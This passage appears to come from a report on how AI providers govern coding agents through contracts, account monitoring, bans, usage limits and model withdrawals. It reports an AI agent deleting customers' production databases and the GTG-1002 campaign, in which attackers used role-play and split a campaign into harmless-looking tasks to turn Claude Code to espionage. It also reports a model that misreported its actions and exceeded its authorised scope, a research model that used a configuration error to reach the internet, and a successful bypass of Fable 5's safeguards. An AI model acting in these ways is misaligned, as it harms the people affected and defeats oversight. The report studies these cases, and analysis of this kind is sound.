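The contracts are much clearer about who is responsible after an agent acts. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for every input and every action Claude takes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cursor and Replit, and finds that this arrangement is usual.

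Treude started from an earlier catalogue of 90 coding assistants, added tools from industry summaries, and kept those with public terms. This gave 14 documents, in the versions available on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read them independently and sorted the clauses under four themes: ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and delegation to automated systems. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

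The nine providers generally left customers with both the rights to the output and the responsibility for checking it. Anthropic states in capitals that customers use its services at their own risk, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or an amount based on what the customer paid. Cursor and Replit go further and require customers to indemnify them, that is, to cover certain losses their use causes the company. Replit's terms in the sample date from August 2025, the month after its agent deleted SaaStr's production database.

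OpenAI indemnifies API and business customers against claims that their use of its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers can lose this protection if they disable or ignore relevant safety features, among other exceptions. The indemnity doesn't cover deleted data, so a customer who removes an agent's approval prompts loses no protection against that risk.

Treude also finds that the documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what the user wanted, however much the agent did alone. The terms don't distinguish between starting an agent, approving its plan, carrying out a change and releasing that change. Developers seldom see their duties under the terms in the product itself, and may see the terms only when they open an account.

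Anthropic reserves the right to warn, limit or suspend customers, and its automatic safeguards block some outputs. Treude's conclusion that the contracts leave enforcement "entirely to users and organizations", with no technical means of applying the rules, is therefore too broad. It is more accurate for rules about how a task must be done. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a loan recommendation, but its API returns the recommendation whether or not the customer has such a reviewer.

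The study is short and preliminary. It gives no measure of how often the two readers agreed before they discussed a clause, and one of the 14 documents is a service-level agreement, a contract mainly about a service's availability. The study also predates the autumn revisions. OpenAI's clause on dots now spells out what users must do to supervise an agent, which answers part of Treude's complaint that the terms were written for assistants under close human control, but it still leaves all of the supervision to the user.

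There is a good case for leaving the choice of safeguards to users. OpenAI can't tell from its servers whether a laptop holds a company's passwords or nothing of value, but the laptop's owner can. A flat ban on bypass mode would also block people who follow Anthropic's advice and isolate the agent. Requiring a person to approve every action would be no better, since Claude Code users already approve nearly every prompt. A standard such as "appropriate to the task" lets one contract cover both a hobby project and a hospital, and users who know they will bear the loss have a reason to be careful.

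This reasoning works best when the person who chooses the settings is also the one who loses the data. It works less well for a business like PocketOS, whose database held reservations for rental companies that had no say in how closely anyone watched the agent.

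## Account monitoring and suspension

A rule in a usage policy affects a customer only if the provider notices a breach and acts on it. Providers therefore monitor traffic for signs of misuse, employ people to investigate, and close accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have caught spies, fraudsters and propagandists this way, but both look mainly for people who mean harm.

### From signal to sanction

Enforcement usually begins with software. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that sort requests into acceptable and suspicious ones, on the traffic between its customers and Claude. Some block an answer immediately. Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean that the customer has broken the policy, which is sensible because a security researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Other systems alert staff. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous abilities,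 told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that these systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are search patterns that security firms use to recognise malicious code.

Misuse often looks innocent in a single request. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than twenty dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks, under more than 4,700 invented identities. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

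Providers therefore also look at the whole account. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that the company warns API customers when violating behaviour across their entire account reaches certain thresholds. A business that serves thousands of people through one account could presumably receive a warning because of a few of them.

Human investigators take over in the more serious cases, sometimes after a report from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports for the services the act covers.

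Investigators can read much of what customers wrote. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) draws on internal work reports that the operators uploaded to ChatGPT for editing, including their plans for keeping social media accounts alive. Anthropic reconstructed thousands of messages from several weeks of one researcher's conversations. How long providers keep such records depends on the product and the contract. Some business customers arrange for zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps none.

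If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, in which case members whose own accounts are in good standing see a button to request a review. Banned individuals can log in to appeal, export their data (with some restrictions) and delete their account. According to Anthropic's help page, replies to appeals are currently slower than usual.

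### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The latest total is 11.4 million, from the July update of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Older figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January update of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 come second-hand from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects official disclosures.

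| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the company does not explain why. With roughly 63,000 bans a day, software must be making most of the decisions. Many of the banned accounts may never have belonged to a real customer, and one person can add ten thousand bans to the total by opening that many false accounts.

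The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled over the same period. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The 11% success rate can't be applied to all bans, because about 96% of banned accounts never led to an appeal. Some of their owners surely knew they were running fake accounts, while others may have been honest people who gave up. Replies to appeals take time, so some reversals probably concern bans from the previous period.

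Anthropic bans accounts for breaching its usage policy or terms of service, or for use from a country it does not serve, but it does not publish how many bans fall under each ground. It gives a separate count only for child safety, where it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. It banned more than two million accounts in 2025. For a study of attackers' methods, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Even if these are only some of the cyber cases, a typical ban evidently has little to do with hacking.

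OpenAI's threat reports count operations rather than accounts. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Its June 2026 report describes two clusters of accounts that it banned for covert political influence but does not give the number of accounts in each. The two companies' figures therefore can't be used to compare their strictness, and neither set covers Google's customers.

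### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented example of effective monitoring is Anthropic's detection of a spying operation in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002.

The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and used Claude Code to attack them. They posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched networks for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, gathered passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of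 the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's report does not give a start date for the campaign. Graham told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company detected it within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, so the group's preparations may have begun earlier. The role-play and the division of labour had hidden the purpose of individual requests, but the sustained attack on many organisations eventually set off an alarm in one of Anthropic's automated systems. People began investigating immediately.

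Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers may have kept some access for more than three weeks after the first confirmed attack, since Anthropic was still finding accounts during those ten days. Anthropic later shared technical traces of the campaign with other AI companies, improved its classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

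By then, Anthropic could not undo some of the damage. It found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying, and banning a Claude account cannot remove an intruder from a network.

CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that members of Congress pressed Graham on why detection had taken two weeks, and that he stressed the attackers' resources and sophistication. Anthropic officials had earlier told the site that, to find malicious activity, they relied mostly on monitoring users' behaviour and less on safeguards inside the model. Because monitoring needs behaviour to observe, the first victims of a new method are likely to be exposed before the provider acts.

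Two weeks may be quick for catching professional spies, and without the provider's records the victims might have learned of the intrusions much later or not at all. But an agent's accident can be over in seconds, as at PocketOS. If the provider acts against the account days or even an hour later, it could prevent only that customer's next accident.

GTG-1002 also shows that supervising an agent closely is not a reliable sign of good intent. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The spies kept a person in charge of the steps that mattered most to them, whereas Imoto left no one in charge when he went to bed.

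### Sanctions for poor supervision

The threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI describe no case of a provider warning or suspending a customer merely for supervising an agent badly. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the reports are about malicious use, Anthropic publishes its ban totals without reasons, and warnings sent by email are not public. But there is also little reason to expect such cases, because neither company's policy contains a general rule against leaving an agent unsupervised.

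Lack of information is only part of the explanation. Anthropic can tell when Claude Code starts in bypass mode, and its monitoring has flagged sessions in which an agent did serious harm. It used both kinds of data to argue for auto mode. Its public response to careless supervision has been to change the product, which is arguably better than punishing the customer because a new default reaches people before an accident and doesn't require proof that they were careless.

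Suspending individuals fairly would be much harder, because an agent in a sealed container and one running unrestricted on a laptop full of passwords could send Anthropic much the same traffic. Anthropic's estimates of how often people are involved in agents' work are rough averages across many customers, so they are not enough evidence to close a particular account.

A careless customer could still lose an account indirectly. If an unsupervised agent tried a password it had come across on another company's server, it could trigger the same alarms as a deliberate intrusion. The provider would ban the account for the intrusion, and the customer could raise their lack of intent on appeal. But Imoto's rogue add-on and the deletion at PocketOS caused harm on the customer's own systems, where the activity looks like ordinary software work to an outsider.

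### Where the provider loses sight of the customer

Any attempt to enforce rules on supervision would also run into the gaps that hamper enforcement against malicious users.

With zero data retention, a classifier can in principle still judge each request as it arrives, but investigators have no stored conversations to search afterwards. Hospitals and banks can have good reasons to want zero retention, but it removes the evidence that matters most when somebody spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did.

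Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their exchanges. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after a classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a dangerous virus more transmissible. The company banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic now considers stored data and checks on customers' identities necessary for offering its strongest biological capabilities safely.

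Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's usage policy applies there too, but the cloud company holds the customer's account, so Anthropic probably needs that company's help to identify or cut off a user. A customer banned on one platform may still have access through another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms so that no single ban could shut them down.

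These resellers served AI companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is known as distillation. They used large numbers of false accounts, more than 20,000 at once in one network, and replaced each one that Anthropic banned, so banning a single account did little to hinder them. When Anthropic released a new model during one such campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

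An account may also serve more than one person. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account that a reseller used as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A warning to that account would have gone to the reseller, so the customers might never have seen it. They could also buy access from someone else.

Stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to connect to a model) make an intruder's activity look like a genuine customer's. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring eventually found both, but the key owners' legitimate traffic made the attackers' requests harder to pick out.

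Anthropic says that such keys most often come from legitimate customers who exposed them by mistake, for instance in an app or published code. Imoto's agent nearly exposed one of his keys in this way. If it had exposed a key for an AI service, an attacker could have used the key, and the provider would have seen the attacks under the careless customer's name.

### Whether monitoring deters

A defender of closed providers could answer that enforcement can be useful even if it catches few people. Customers know that the company has their name and card number and may be able to read what they send, so even the many who never receive a warning might behave better than someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

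This is plausible for malicious users. The GTG-1002 operators went to great lengths to hide, which suggests that they expected consequences, and hiding took time away from their attacks. Claude's refusals were enough of a problem for the developers of the platform for life scientists that they built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Less determined people presumably give up, but nobody can count them because they never appear in threat reports.

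The same example shows the limits of deterrence by one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that hostile users may switch between AI models at different stages of their work. A provider that deters such a user protects its own service, but the public is safer only if the alternatives are less capable or equally well guarded.

Careless users' behaviour suggests that they have nothing to fear from being identified, contrary to what the argument assumes. Imoto, Yegge and Grigorev all published accounts of what had gone wrong with their agents, which they would probably not have done if they had expected their provider to punish them for running agents unsupervised. Anthropic's dialog for bypass mode does not suggest that the account is at risk.

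Identification may still change how companies behave. Anthropic adds up violations across an API customer's whole account and can put an organisation on hold, so one employee's agent could interrupt everyone's work. This gives a firm whose product depends on Claude a reason to keep its agents away from other people's systems. But the risk of a ban gives the firm almost no reason to protect its own database, because an agent that deletes that database has probably broken none of the provider's rules.

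## Rate limits, prices and rules on outside tools

Usage limits and prices affect every customer, including those who have broken no rule. An agent that has used up its allowance stops working whatever its permission settings, even in bypass mode. Usage limits are therefore harder to avoid than confirmation prompts, although customers can usually pay for more usage.

### How providers meter use

API customers pay by volume, and the provider caps how many requests and tokens they can send per minute. These caps usually rise in tiers as a customer spends more. A customer's agents generally share a cap, so it limits how many can work at once. It doesn't limit how long one agent can run, because the allowance keeps renewing.

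Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so providers also cap their total use. Claude Code has two limits, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. The first applies to a five-hour window that opens with the user's first message, and it restrains short bursts of heavy work. The second resets at a fixed time every seven days and restrains sustained use. Codex has the same two limits, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*.

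The table shows one expensive plan from each provider. The figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), Clubic's *OpenAI renonce à réduire l’usage de ChatGPT Pro et double les limites* and TecnoAndroid's *Antigravity, Google rimuove Gemini 4 Argon e azzera le quote*.

| Plan | Allowance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Ultra, $200 a month | Ten times the weekly use of the $20 Pro plan; no five-hour limit for verified accounts | End of October 2026 |
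| ChatGPT Pro, $200 a month | Double its earlier allowance for Codex, which was 20 times that of the Plus plan | October 2026 |
| Google AI Ultra, in Antigravity | Google reset everyone's quota but did not state its size | 30 November 2026 |

These allowances also change often. In November, OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of its new GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, Codex subscribers ran through their quota 40% faster with the Astra version and 25% faster with Sol. From December, OpenAI is merging the ChatGPT and Codex allowances. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports that Google AI Ultra subscribers noticed a smaller quota after the latest reset. Someone planning a long run would have trouble predicting how long the allowance will last.

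### A week's allowance and a single command

The published multiples don't convert into hours, but one customer's complaint gives a rough idea of how long a limit lasts. Kiến Thức's *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí* describes a user on Claude's Team plan who reached his weekly limit about 30.5 hours after it reset. Those are elapsed hours, and he may have slept for some of them or run several agents at once.

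If a single agent worked continuously, the week's allowance would cover Imoto's 24-hour run with six and a half hours to spare, or nearly four eight-hour nights. Three agents working in parallel would use it up in about ten hours.

A destructive command uses a tiny part of this allowance. OpenAI advertises up to 300 tokens a second in Codex's fastest mode, which it says is up to eight times the standard speed, so the standard speed is roughly 37 tokens a second. At that rate an agent would write about 4.1 million tokens in 30.5 hours. A command that deletes a database, with a sentence of explanation, might take 300 tokens, so the allowance would cover nearly 14,000 of them.

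This calculation is rough because it combines an OpenAI speed with an Anthropic customer's hours, and agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs. Processing the earlier conversation before each action also uses up allowance. But even if every command used a hundred times as much, the week's allowance would still cover more than 130 commands.

A weekly cap therefore limits how long a customer's agents can work and how many he can keep running, but not how much damage one action does. Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to cause an accident, and a customer who halves his agents' hours might roughly halve his risk. The deletion at PocketOS took seconds, though, and an agent could do the same in its first hour of the week.

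Caps can occasionally cause trouble themselves. If an agent reaches its limit halfway through moving a database, the move stays unfinished, and overnight there may be nobody to notice.

Customers with enough money can also go past the cap, so for them it works like a price. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December*, OpenAI's subscribers will be able to wait for a reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits.

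Charging by volume probably discourages aimless runs more than a subscription does. Imoto's bill of $387 came to about $16 an hour, so he had some reason to ask whether the next hour was worth the money. Subscribers pay nothing extra for the next hour until they reach their cap.

### Why Anthropic introduced weekly limits, and why limits have risen

Anthropic announced its weekly limits in July 2025, and they took effect on 28 August. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. In an email to subscribers, copied by tankenmate (2025) in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*, Anthropic also said that some people were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access,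 and that both these breaches and continuous background use were straining its capacity.

Anthropic did not object to continuous running itself. It wrote, "These uses are remarkable and we want to enable them", but said a few extreme cases were too costly. VentureBeat reported that developers complained Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done.

The limits may still have restrained some careless users by accident. Anthropic's later figures show that people with the most sessions use full auto-approval more often, so a cap on the heaviest users probably restricts some people who leave agents unwatched.

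Since then, Anthropic has mostly raised the limits. It permanently doubled the five-hour allowance on 6 May 2026. A week later it began a promotion that raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Vonk writes that in August Anthropic extended the promotion for the fourth time, saying it hoped to make the increase permanent but warning that capacity might be tight. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports a permanent rise of 25% from 14 September. This left weekly limits about a sixth lower than during the promotion.

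Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers, with one apparent safeguard. Newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic has verified them, which it says is to prevent fraud and abuse. Verification confirms something about a customer's identity or payment, but probably nothing about how they supervise their agents.

OpenAI's changes follow customer demand even more closely. It planned to halve the Codex allowance of its $200 plan from 30 October, but after subscribers objected, it cancelled the cut and doubled the limits of all its Pro plans. It also counts use of dots, its always-on assistants, separately from Codex, so a dot working in the background doesn't use up the Codex allowance.

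Google removed several models from Antigravity in November to concentrate computing capacity on the popular ones. TecnoAndroid counts 18 special resets of Antigravity quotas since 21 May.

These companies said they tightened limits because of cost, capacity and abuse of accounts. When they loosened limits, they cited reasons including new computing capacity, growing numbers of users, customers' objections and their own billing mistakes. None of the reports on these changes mentions a concern about agents working unsupervised.

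### Subscriptions in outside agent programs

The providers enforced their rules on outside programs much more firmly. The disputes mostly concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines with another company's model. Subscribers could log in with a Claude or Antigravity account and run OpenClaw on their plan's allowance. TBPN Digest (2026) put the cost of using Claude through a subscription at about a tenth of the API price.

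#### Anthropic

Anthropic began blocking these logins in February 2026, according to TBPN Digest. In early April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover use through tools like OpenClaw. The Decoder (2026) reports that users could still log in but had to buy extra usage or connect through the API. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason.

The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs of up to 50 times what they had paid before. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* gives a first-hand example, in which the writer faced paying $25 to $50 a day for an assistant that reviewed documents, reorganised files and wrote code, and found this unacceptable. The new price therefore put pressure on people to run their agents less, but it applied equally to those who supervised them closely.

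In May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would give subscribers a monthly credit for outside programs, worth $20 to $200 depending on their plan. VentureBeat noted that the credit would expire if unused and would buy usage at API rates. Anthropic paused the compromise on 15 June.

Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that use through third-party apps still draws on subscription limits, which seems to contradict the April announcement. Its *Legal and compliance* page bars outside developers from offering Claude logins in their products or sending their users' requests through subscription accounts, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A developer who builds on a customer's subscription clearly breaks this rule, but it is less clear whether a private OpenClaw user does.

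The reports of the April change describe new charges, not suspended accounts. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic never fully stopped people from using Claude in OpenClaw.

#### Google

In February 2026 Google restricted Antigravity accounts that had been used through OpenClaw. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said "malicious usage" had degraded the service. In *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, DeepakNess repeats a claim that some people had lost their entire Google accounts, but Mohan said the block covered only Antigravity.

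On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the rule against these tools, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google's list of prohibited programs included OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Google advised anyone who wanted to use a different coding agent to pay for an API key.

Suspensions continued after that. In *WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported losing his account in March after Google's Gemini model recommended a tool for connecting Antigravity to another program. In *Appeal Request*, another user asked for his account back after using OpenCode for personal projects, saying he hadn't fully understood the rule.

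Google clarified its terms on 1 December, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Antigravity 为所有用户重置 Gemini 额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用 AGY*. Other agent programs may now call an unmodified copy of Antigravity through a supported interface, and Antigravity's command-line program may run without a user present. Customers still may not use their Antigravity login directly in outside software, use the service only to supply model output to another agent, or share or resell their quota. Mohan said that penalties would affect only Antigravity and that users could appeal.

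#### OpenAI

TBPN Digest reported in February that OpenAI had signalled that its subscriptions would keep working in OpenClaw. The report is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, but it fits the company's interests at the time, since OpenAI had just hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. Steinberger later called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

#### Whether caution played a part

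There is little sign that it did. Mohan used the word "malicious", but the harm he complained of was slower service for other customers. Anthropic and Google also still let anyone who paid for API use run the same agent program. Switching to an API key changed only an OpenClaw user's bill, and the agent could still use the same files, passwords and permissions.

Google's list of prohibited programs supports the same conclusion. It included Claude Code, which has its own permission modes, so Google evidently did not choose which outside programs to prohibit by how well they supervise an agent.

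The rules could have a protective side effect. Customers who have to use the provider's unmodified program also get its default prompts and checks, which an outside program may lack. But the unmodified programs include bypass modes, and Google's new terms explicitly allow unattended runs.

These cases show that providers can detect and act against uses they dislike, even when the customer means no harm. Google suspended paying customers because of the program they used, including one who was working on personal projects. Neither company has tried anything comparable against customers who run its own agent in bypass mode on an ordinary computer, partly because an outside program is easier to recognise than poor supervision.

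### The commercial pull towards longer runs

Metering can discourage users from keeping safety checks on. Claude Code's reviewer used some extra tokens each time it checked an action, so a subscription lasted slightly longer in bypass mode. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the reviewer, and it planned to do the same for API and cloud customers. This removed a financial reason to turn the reviewer off and also made long unattended runs cheaper.

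Codex users face a similar choice. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reported that the automated reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models his organisation had chosen. He asked whether this counted against the organisation's limits. A reply suggested that if the reviewer used too many tokens, he could approve actions himself again or "even loosen" his policies. Nobody in the thread settled whether OpenAI charges for the reviews.

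Anthropic has promoted the roughly 25% higher output of business customers who adopted auto mode. Those customers may already have been more productive, so the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. But the message to prospective customers is that fewer interruptions mean more finished work. Anthropic also cites Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and return code for people to review in the morning.

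Competition adds to the pressure on providers to encourage heavy use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes OpenAI using Anthropic's restrictions to attract heavy users to Codex. According to Codex Resets, a site that tracks announcements by the head of Codex, OpenAI repeatedly reset everyone's limits in July as the number of active users passed milestones. OpenAI also suspended the five-hour limit, which the announcement said would let users "discover how ambitious you can be".

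Providers plausibly have a commercial interest in caution too, because serious accidents lose them customers. eWeek blamed Claude, not Cursor or Railway, in its headline about PocketOS, and a bank choosing a coding agent would surely notice such stories. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks altogether, which suggests that some businesses want protection as well as speed.

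There is little public evidence on how many customers leave after an accident. Grigorev and Yegge blamed themselves when their agents caused damage, and providers' contracts put most losses on the customer. By contrast, complaints about limits quickly led OpenAI to reverse a planned cut to them.

The fear of losing customers probably leads providers to favor safeguards that don't interrupt work. An automated reviewer is easy to sell because it prevents some accidents without making anyone wait. A rule that paused every agent after an hour until its user returned would also protect some careless customers, but it would stop Nuro's overnight research, and a competitor could win customers like Nuro by leaving the rule out.

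## Withholding, pausing and withdrawing models

Besides slowing customers down with limits and prices, a provider can withhold a model altogether. It can sell a capability only to people it has vetted, cancel a release, or switch off a model that customers already use. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026, mostly out of concern about hacking or about their own research. Only one of their measures comes close to supervising an ordinary customer's agent.

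### Vetted access and refused requests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. A model reaches the framework's top level for cybersecurity, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached this level.

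By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers, reserving them for a small group of testers and then for Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

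Everyone else gets a version that OpenAI trained to refuse advanced hacking requests, and classifiers on its servers check the traffic. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

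Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 is the version for general use, with classifiers set to block even some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At launch, only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it.

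Strict refusals also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates when OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

These arrangements depend on what a request is about and who sends it. OpenAI's high-risk label concerns cyber abuse, not poor supervision. Imoto's overnight run on a side project would not have triggered any of these restrictions, except by mistake.

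### A monitor that can stop a customer's agent

OpenAI released Astra with another check, which looks for misbehaviour by the agent itself. Classifiers monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the task may pause until the user has reviewed the action. Elsewhere, including the API, the task stops.

This measure could do more than any other in this section to restrain a careless customer. Because it also covers the API, it presumably works when a developer has built an agent program without any confirmation prompts. The monitor should detect an agent that uses an access token it finds to delete something outside its task, as the one at PocketOS did. A pause could also end an overnight run, because the user would be asleep when Codex asked for a review.

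The monitor has several weaknesses as a restraint. In Codex it hands the decision back to the user, who may approve without reading. It looks for unauthorised actions, so it would probably ignore a risky step, such as installing an add-on, that falls within a vague request. It covers only what OpenAI calls Astra-class models, so an irritated customer may be able to avoid it by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI's announcement gives no miss rate but warns of false alarms, including on long-running agent tasks. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions.

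### A shelved release and a suspended model

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

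Such faults matter most when users barely supervise the agent. A user who reads every command may notice that the agent has strayed, but one who reads only its summary the next morning depends on that summary being true. OpenAI's reasons for withholding this model were therefore unusually relevant to careless use.

However, customers kept the models they already had. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two smaller GPT-6 models a week earlier and promised more soon. By November, Codex subscribers were using an Astra version of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had good reason to keep a badly behaved model from customers, but the decision did not change how they could run the others.

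Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected customers more abruptly. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The script got a normal reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error at 6:59.

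The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models, including its own older ones and Kimi K2.7 from China, and found that they could do them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others can repeat the comparison.

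The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers the next day, 19 days after the suspension. It had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

For those 19 days, the suspension applied to every customer who had chosen Fable 5, including those running it in bypass mode. But it applied equally to agents in sealed containers and agents running on laptops without isolation. A careless user could switch to Opus 4.8 and continue with the same settings.

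### Pauses in the companies' own work

Other measures applied to the companies' own research. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

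OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

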